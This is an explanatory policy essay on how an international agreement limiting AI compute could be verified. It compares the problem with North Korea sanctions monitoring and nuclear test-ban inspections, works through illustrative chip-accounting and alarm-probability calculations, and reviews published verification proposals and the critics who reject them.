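The United Nations Security Council created a Panel of Experts in 2009 to report on violations of its sanctions on North Korea. One of the panel's hardest jobs was checking compliance with a limit on refined oil imports, which the Council set at 500,000 barrels a year from 2018. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, but tankers serving North Korea often switched off the signal or sent a false identity. So the panel compared the signals with satellite images of ports and with photographs of ships transferring oil at sea.

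This evidence could show that a tanker had arrived but seldom how much oil it carried. The United States therefore calculated deliveries by assuming that tankers were a third, half or 90 percent full. If tankers with a combined capacity of 1.2 million barrels visited in one year, they would have delivered 400,000 barrels if a third full, which is within the limit, but 600,000 if half full, which exceeds it. Estimating how many chips a building holds from its cooling equipment involves the same difficulty.

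Russia and China said the American evidence was insufficient. The Council's sanctions committee decides by consensus, so the two countries could stop it from declaring that North Korea had exceeded the limit.

The panel also searched other countries' customs statistics for banned trade, then asked those governments to explain what it found. Some replied that a clerk had entered the code for North Korea when the trading partner was South Korea. Their answers helped the panel weed out some false alarms, and it often published the replies so that readers could judge them.

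The experts on the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea came from governments that disagreed about sanctions, including the United States, Russia and China. In 2018 the panel changed a report after Russian objections, and the United States blocked release of the revised version. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, and its mandate ended on April 30.

Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team that October to continue the work. It combines its members' intelligence with shipping data, satellite images and other open sources. In its first report, published in May 2025, the team estimated that Russian ships had carried as many as nine million artillery and rocket rounds from North Korea in 2024. Ship tracking can show that the voyages took place, but the estimate of how many rounds they carried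 must depend on other evidence about the cargo.

Russia has no seat on the team and can't veto its reports, but it rejects the team's authority. Under a compute agreement between the United States and China, the monitoring body might never report a violation if each side could block its findings. If one side ran it alone, the other would have little reason to believe those findings. The parties could let technical staff publish evidence and the accused government's reply without a vote, and vote only on what to do next.

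### Three inspections or seven

Governments have previously had to decide how much doubt to accept in an agreement. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty was acceptable. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year exempted underground tests.

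The number of inspections alone could not settle the dispute, as a simplified calculation shows. If instruments recorded 70 ambiguous tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random, seven inspections would give a 10 percent chance of visiting the site of any particular tremor. If better instruments left only ten ambiguous tremors, three inspections would give a 30 percent chance. Commercial intelligence could similarly make each inspection under a compute agreement more useful by ruling out compliant buildings.

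However, better evidence does not always make agreement easier. Critics of a test ban pointed out that a cheat could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Muffling was possible, but nobody knew how practical it would be, so opponents of the ban could assume it was easy and supporters could assume it was hard. Daley expects a similar argument about hidden training runs. He also thinks better monitoring may frighten the monitored state, because records of chip use could reveal a laboratory's schedule or a country's military capacity. That state might then restrict access, which would leave more doubt and lead its rival to demand more inspections.

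Open sources avoid part of this problem, since a government gives up nothing new when an analyst buys a picture of its cooling towers. But they do not resolve the doubt that made inspections necessary in 1963. Daley recommends that the two sides test monitoring methods together before they negotiate a limit. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, and their work became part of the verification system for the 1996 comprehensive test ban, but the process took two decades.

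### Where chips are different

Nuclear material leaves traces that a violator may not be able to clean up. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites it visited in Iran in 2019 and 2020, even though Iran had tried to sanitize the sites. Chips emit no distinctive radiation and leave no such residue. An inspector who reached a data hall after its owner had removed 13,000 H100s might find heavy power cables and cooling pipes, but ordinary servers could have used these.

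Chips are also far more numerous than nuclear facilities. Nvidia alone has shipped millions, and thousands of companies can legally own them. Uranium enrichment plants are so rare that finding an undeclared one is serious evidence of a violation by itself, whereas a few hundred AI chips found in an office would usually be in ordinary commercial use.

Nuclear reactors, like AI chips, have civilian uses, but making bomb material requires enriching uranium or chemically separating plutonium, which few countries do. The owner of an AI cluster can switch from answering customers' questions to a prohibited training run by changing the software. Daley, drawing on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, places AI chips between missile silos, which are easy to see and recognize, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons.

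The IAEA has also been able to keep its 8-kilogram figure for plutonium for decades, because the amount needed for a bomb depends largely on physics. A compute threshold would have to keep falling as algorithms improved. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a limit that took governments two years to negotiate would be nine times too high by the time they agreed to it.

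## Testing the combined evidence against specific commitments

Nuclear inspectors add up the material a state should have and compare the total with what they measure. A body monitoring a compute agreement could try the same with chips. It would estimate how many chips the factories had made, subtract those already accounted for, and try to find out what happened to the rest. The calculation would combine production estimates, trade records, court cases and satellite images, and would include the errors in all of them.

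### Chips made, minus chips found

The table gives a simplified example. The production total is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the world's stock in March 2026. The other entries are invented, and they are optimistic because Epoch AI's database of known data centers covers less than half of the world's compute. The 15 percent error on production is how far Epoch AI's estimate was from the Blackwell count that Nvidia disclosed.

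| Entry | H100e | Assumed error |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 20 million | 15%, or 3 million |
| Installed at known sites | 15 million | 10%, or 1.5 million |
| In transit, in storage or scrapped | 3 million | 30%, or 0.9 million |
| Unexplained | 2 million | 3.5 million |

If the three errors are unrelated, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(3.0² + 1.5² + 0.9²) ≈ 3.5 million

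So the result could mean that 5.5 million H100e were missing, or that none were. If all three errors were in the same direction, the result would be off by 5.4 million.

Halving the error for known sites, perhaps by buying many more satellite images, would only cut the combined error from 3.5 to 3.2 million. Halving the production error would cut it to 2.3 million.

The problem also grows with the industry. If the compute sold each quarter keeps growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, then within a year companies will add about 30 million H100e to a stock of 20 million. A 15 percent error on the new chips alone would be 4.5 million H100e, more than twice what China probably had at the end of 2025.

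### Three percent of the world, a third of China

Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through 2025, about 3 percent of world compute and about a third of China's. The global calculation could detect a loss of that size only if its combined error were no more than about half the loss, or 330,000 H100e, which is less than 2 percent of production. Detecting a loss of 13,000 H100e, which could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, would require an error of about 0.03 percent.

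Yet Epoch AI points out that 660,000 H100e was comparable to the entire stock of xAI, a leading American AI company, at the time. At 1.6 million, the top of Epoch AI's range, smuggled chips would have made up most of China's AI compute. The comparison with xAI somewhat overstates the strategic effect, because xAI could use its chips on one project, while smugglers probably sold theirs to many buyers. But a single buyer with only 2 percent of the smuggled compute would have had about 13,000 H100e.

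Calculating a balance for China alone avoids the huge global total, but smuggling would show up only as a surplus of chips beyond those China had made or legally imported. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100e in those two ways by the end of 2025. Investigators would have to locate more than that inside China before the count proved that even one chip had arrived illegally. The five Chinese sites in Epoch AI's database in early November 2026 held about 337,000 H100e.

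Violations of export controls can be detected without a full count of China's chips. If no one may ship a particular chip model to China, finding one rack of it there is evidence of a violation. A cap on China's total stock would require a full count, since each chip would be legal on its own and only the total could break the agreement.

### What an alarm should change

A treaty body would mostly get warning signs, such as imports that exceed what declared sites could use, and seldom proof. It would have to decide how seriously to take each warning.

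Suppose the body thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a government is running a large undeclared data center. If the government is cheating, there is a 60 percent chance of at least one alarm in a year. If it is honest, there is still a 20 percent chance, because shipments sit in warehouses and analysts make mistakes. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. After a year with an alarm, the chance of cheating is:

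(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 25 percent

If the next year brings no alarms, it falls to:

(0.25 × 0.40) ÷ (0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.80) ≈ 14 percent

The government is still under slightly more suspicion than at the start, because an alarm triples the odds that it is cheating and a quiet year only halves them. Either result is much weaker evidence about a small cluster, which might raise the chance of an alarm only from 20 percent to 25 percent.

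| | Large site | Small cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm in a year if the government is cheating | 60% | 25% |
| Chance of an alarm in a year if it is honest | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of cheating at the start | 10% | 10% |
| After a year with an alarm | 25% | 12.2% |
| After a further year without one | 14.3% | 11.5% |

For the small cluster, two years of monitoring would tell the treaty body almost nothing.

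Long quiet periods can also be misleading, because a site that was well hidden last year is probably still well hidden. Starting again from 10 percent, five quiet years in a row would cut the chance of a large hidden site to 0.35 percent if each year were a fresh test. But suppose a third of cheating governments would hide their site so well that it caused no extra alarms, while the rest would set off an alarm in 80 percent of years. The average chance of an alarm in the first year is still 60 percent, but after five quiet years the chance of a hidden site would be 3.6 percent, about ten times higher. More quiet years would hardly lower it, so lowering it further would require a different kind of evidence.

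### When two sources are really one

Suppose that two sources raise an alarm in the same year, each as reliable as the one in the large-site example. If they are independent, the chance of cheating rises from 10 to 50 percent. If the second source only repeats the first one's data, the chance rises to 25 percent. If the second source copies the first one half the time and works independently otherwise, it rises to about 31 percent. A treaty body that mistook this last case for two independent findings would put the chance of cheating at 50 percent instead of 31.

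The evidence on smuggling shows how hard it can be to tell these cases apart. The five deals that Epoch AI lists as both diversion and resale total only about 9,000 H100e. The larger uncertainty is how much of the roughly 44,000 H100e that the Financial Times reported were for sale in China came from the alleged Super Micro scheme. If all of it did, every chip on the resale list would also be on the diversion list.

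A treaty body should therefore count original observations instead of reports. If three research firms cite the same customs record, their reports count as one observation, and a photograph of the servers would count as a second.

### Judging the five commitments

The table gives rough judgments for the five commitments, based on how commercial evidence has performed so far. The judgments assume that governments offer no extra help.

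| Commitment | Detection probability | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on chip production | High for a 30% excess at listed companies; low in China | Few, if the alarm threshold is well above the cap | 3 to 6 months; a year or more in China |
| Cap on a country's stock | Low, unless the excess is very large | Many | A year or more |
| Ban on transfers | Moderate for a large, repeated scheme; low for one shipment | Some, from storage and legal purchases | 7 months to 2 years or more |
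| Duty to declare large sites | High for a new site with 100,000 chips; low for 5,000 chips in an existing building | Many, until someone checks the building | Often none for new construction; unknown for converted buildings |
| Limits on use | Very low | Many | Usually after the training run |

For a production cap, the treaty body has to choose how far above the cap an estimate must be before it raises an alarm. Suppose 90 percent of an estimator's errors are within 15 percent, the errors follow a bell curve, and the body raises an alarm when estimated output is 15 percent over the cap. A producer exactly at the cap would trigger a false alarm about 5 percent of the time. The body would catch a producer 30 percent over the cap about 90 percent of the time, but would catch one 5 percent over only about 15 percent of the time. If the cap were 10 million chips, a producer 5 percent over would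 be making half a million extra chips. Analysts' estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from 200,000 to 805,000 chips. With that much uncertainty, no threshold would catch many violations without also accusing an honest producer.

A cap on a country's stock is simpler to verify in principle. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier needs only a declaration of who owns what and a check for undeclared clusters, and does not have to know what the chips are doing. But outsiders are particularly bad at finding such clusters. Adding Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips to the 1.2 million H100e that China obtained by other means gives 1.5 to 2.8 million at the end of 2025. If the cap had been 2 million, China could have been anywhere from 500,000 below it to 800,000 above it.

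One confirmed shipment proves a breach of a transfer ban, so proving a breach does not require an accurate total. If each shipment had an independent 25 percent chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one of ten would be 94 percent. Detection would probably come too late to stop a training run, though, and it might not show whether the government was involved. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their own territory. A government that failed to report a smuggler it could reasonably have been expected to notice would then look complicit.

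A commitment to declare large sites gives outsiders their best chance of providing early warning, because they can see construction before the chips arrive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that searching for data centers may be effective if only those with more than 50,000 AI chips matter. A site with 100 MW of total power can hold about that many H100s, and Epoch AI's coverage becomes patchy below roughly that size. Confirming a suspicion about a building would still require a visit.

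Limits on use are the hardest of the five to check from outside. Baker and colleagues consider even power measurements taken inside a data center too coarse to verify a ban on one type of training, and a satellite gets much less detail than a power meter. Commercial evidence would mostly consist of leaks, boasts and the abilities of a finished model. This evidence could emerge after the prohibited work was done, or never, if the violator kept the model for its own use.

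### Chips rented from abroad

A chip may also be in a different country from its user. A cap on China's stock would miss the roughly 1 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies use abroad, and a count of chips in Malaysia would include some of these chips without showing who the customers were.

Until recently, US rules treated owning chips differently from renting them. In guidance dated May 31, the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) told exporters to seek a license for chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies, even outside China. But a data center owned by, say, a Singaporean company could generally rent its chips to those companies.

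A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrowed this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now require a license if they are for data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China. The rule also covers customers from other countries under US arms embargoes. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions.

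The same rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for qualifying buyers with an American headquarters or parent, though the exporter must report those sales.

Outsiders would struggle to check compliance because the evidence is in contracts, invoices and access logs that cloud companies keep private. A customer who rents 13,000 of a data center's 100,000 chips changes nothing that a satellite could photograph. The payments would not stand out much either. At $2 per H100-hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use in one of their calculations, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $56 million, which a customer could split among several subsidiaries and cloud providers.

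False alarms would also be common. An investigator who found a Chinese company among a data center's customers would not know whether it was renting ten chips or ten thousand, and so could not tell whether its use was "significant". License applications should give American officials some of that information. A mutual agreement would need similar records from China, and each side would have to show the other enough of its own records to make its totals believable.

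### What verification researchers would rely on

None of three detailed proposals for verifying AI agreements relies mainly on open sources.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart of MIRI, says verification should make violations harder by multiple orders of magnitude, for instance by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. If 13,000 H100s could finish a run in three months, the violator would have to be limited to about 130 chips, which would need 25 years. Satellites and trade data cannot meet this standard. The report calls a search for secret data centers "unlikely to be the load-bearing part of a verification regime" and proposes tracking chips from the fewer than 20 plants that make the most advanced ones. It adds that the millions of existing chips would be hard to include because nobody has tracked them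 centrally and public estimates are often very uncertain.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use added devices that either record data passing between chips or measure things like power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. If fully developed, each layer should be able to verify compliance by itself. Baker and colleagues also list 15 supplements that they consider too narrow or too easy to evade to form a layer, including satellite images, open sources and information from suppliers.

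But evading a weak method can expose a violator to a stronger one. A government that built a data center underwater to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience building them, and an employee might reveal the project. Commercial intelligence can therefore be useful even if it never finds a hidden site, because hiding from it requires more accomplices and more money.

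According to the paper, a verification system detects violations only about as well as its weakest part does. Suppose inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites, but searches would find only 30 percent of undeclared sites. A sensible violator would use an undeclared site, so the overall detection probability would be about 30 percent, even if more were spent on inspecting declared sites.

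*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is somewhat more positive about what one state can learn without another's help. It says a state can learn the "broad shape" of another's activities, including its investments in compute and power. This makes it harder to get away with a false or incomplete declaration. But one state cannot reliably find out in detail what another's computers are doing, even by hacking them. The report concludes that rules on computing in data centers cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

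The three proposals broadly agree, but they are not fully independent. Scher is also an author of the Oxford-led report, and so is Miles Brundage, who worked with Baker. The proposals' agreement should therefore count for less than agreement among three groups with no members in common.

### The case against counting chips

Some critics reject the whole approach. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a category error to apply the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control to AI. A missile is a weapon wherever it is, but one AI model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon without any change that an inspector could see. They argue that countries compete over computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and that none of these is suited to inspections or ceilings. (A note says that Claude,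 an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, with editing by the two authors.)

They also expect China to cheat while American companies obey the law. They would prefer the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access without seeking its agreement.

The dual-use argument is strong against a ban on particular uses but weaker against a limit on hardware, because enforcing a hardware limit does not require anyone to tell a legal brief from a phishing campaign. Baker and colleagues argue that advanced AI chips are easier to account for than the other ingredients of AI because they are both specialized and bulky. Data and algorithms fit on a small drive, and electricity has many other uses. A limit on chips would therefore restrict the scale of AI work without anyone having to judge its purpose, though it would also restrict a great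 deal of harmless work.

Export controls also depend on tracking chips. Dodge and Hochberg criticize current enforcement as leaky, citing alleged diversion through Singapore. If officials cannot tell where restricted chips have gone, a policy of denial will fail for the same reason a treaty would. But a leaky export control still slows the other side, while a leaky treaty might slow only the side that complies. This is a serious reason not to accept a strict limit when evidence of compliance is weak.

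Counting also becomes less effective over time. Baker and colleagues concede that indefinitely preventing violations that involve a fixed amount of compute is probably not viable, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while societies prepare defenses against what those systems can do.

### What limited cooperation would add

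States could improve the evidence considerably without opening their AI models to foreign inspectors. Each measure in the table would reduce a different error.

| Measure | Error it mainly reduces | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Audited sales ledgers | The error from converting revenue into chips | Secret production; resale after the first sale |
| Serial numbers | Double counting and unnoticed losses | Unregistered chips; labels moved to dummy servers |
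| Declared inventories | The large number of chips whose location nobody knows | False or incomplete declarations |
| Inspection on suspicion | False alarms, and the delay in resolving them | Sites that nobody suspects |

A sales ledger would list every chip sold, its model and its first buyer. Outsiders would no longer have to guess Nvidia's prices to estimate production, which could reduce the error in those estimates from around 15 percent to whatever the auditors missed. Even an error of 0.1 percent on 20 million H100e would be 20,000 H100e, enough for a prohibited training run, so the ledger would not be sufficient by itself.

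Serial numbers would let inspectors test a register by sampling it. Suppose a country registers 2 million chips and secretly moves 13,000 of them to an undeclared site. If inspectors ask to see 460 chips chosen at random from the register, they have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing. Production estimates are far too imprecise to show a loss this small.

The owner must not be able to move chips between visits, and honest losses must be recorded. If 0.1 percent of the chips had broken and been scrapped without an update to the register, a sample of the same size would include at least one of them in about 37 percent of audits. The method also cannot find chips that never entered the register, so someone would have to register every chip as it left the factory. Baker and colleagues suggest extending random checks to cover chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps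 exempting people who own only a few.

Investigators could use declared inventories to identify which sites to compare with their own evidence. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the power a site uses with the power its declared chips should draw. An unexplained excess might indicate undeclared chips, but the comparison becomes difficult when a building mixes old and new chips or contains many ordinary servers.

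Some chips could also help confirm their own location by replying to messages from a trusted server, which times the replies. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its message is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Using several servers can narrow the area further. Avellar expects methods like this to be feasible in about a year at relatively low cost, but notes that they reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. They would therefore have revealed little about the 50,000 chips missing from Megaspeed's sites, which Nvidia said were in storage. Avellar would use these checks first, and send inspectors or ask for a video tour when something looked wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit, but the owner could stage it or fake it with AI.

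The right to inspect suspicious sites would do the most to make alarms useful. In the earlier example, an alarm raised the chance of cheating to 25 percent. Suppose that alarm concerned one building, and that inspections detect 90 percent of real violations and wrongly report a violation at 1 percent of compliant sites. A positive result would raise the chance of cheating to about 97 percent, and a negative result would lower it to about 3 percent. Either result would give the treaty body a much better basis for a decision, but a negative result would provide no evidence about sites that nobody had suspected.

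Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses to an alarm, beginning with a request for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those in past arms control treaties. If the answer is unconvincing, the verifier can investigate a particular company or site more closely, then ask for more intrusive access. In extreme cases, it can demand that the owner switch off some or all of the chips until the question is settled. An agreement could also make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, so that a government could not keep an alarm unresolved by denying access.
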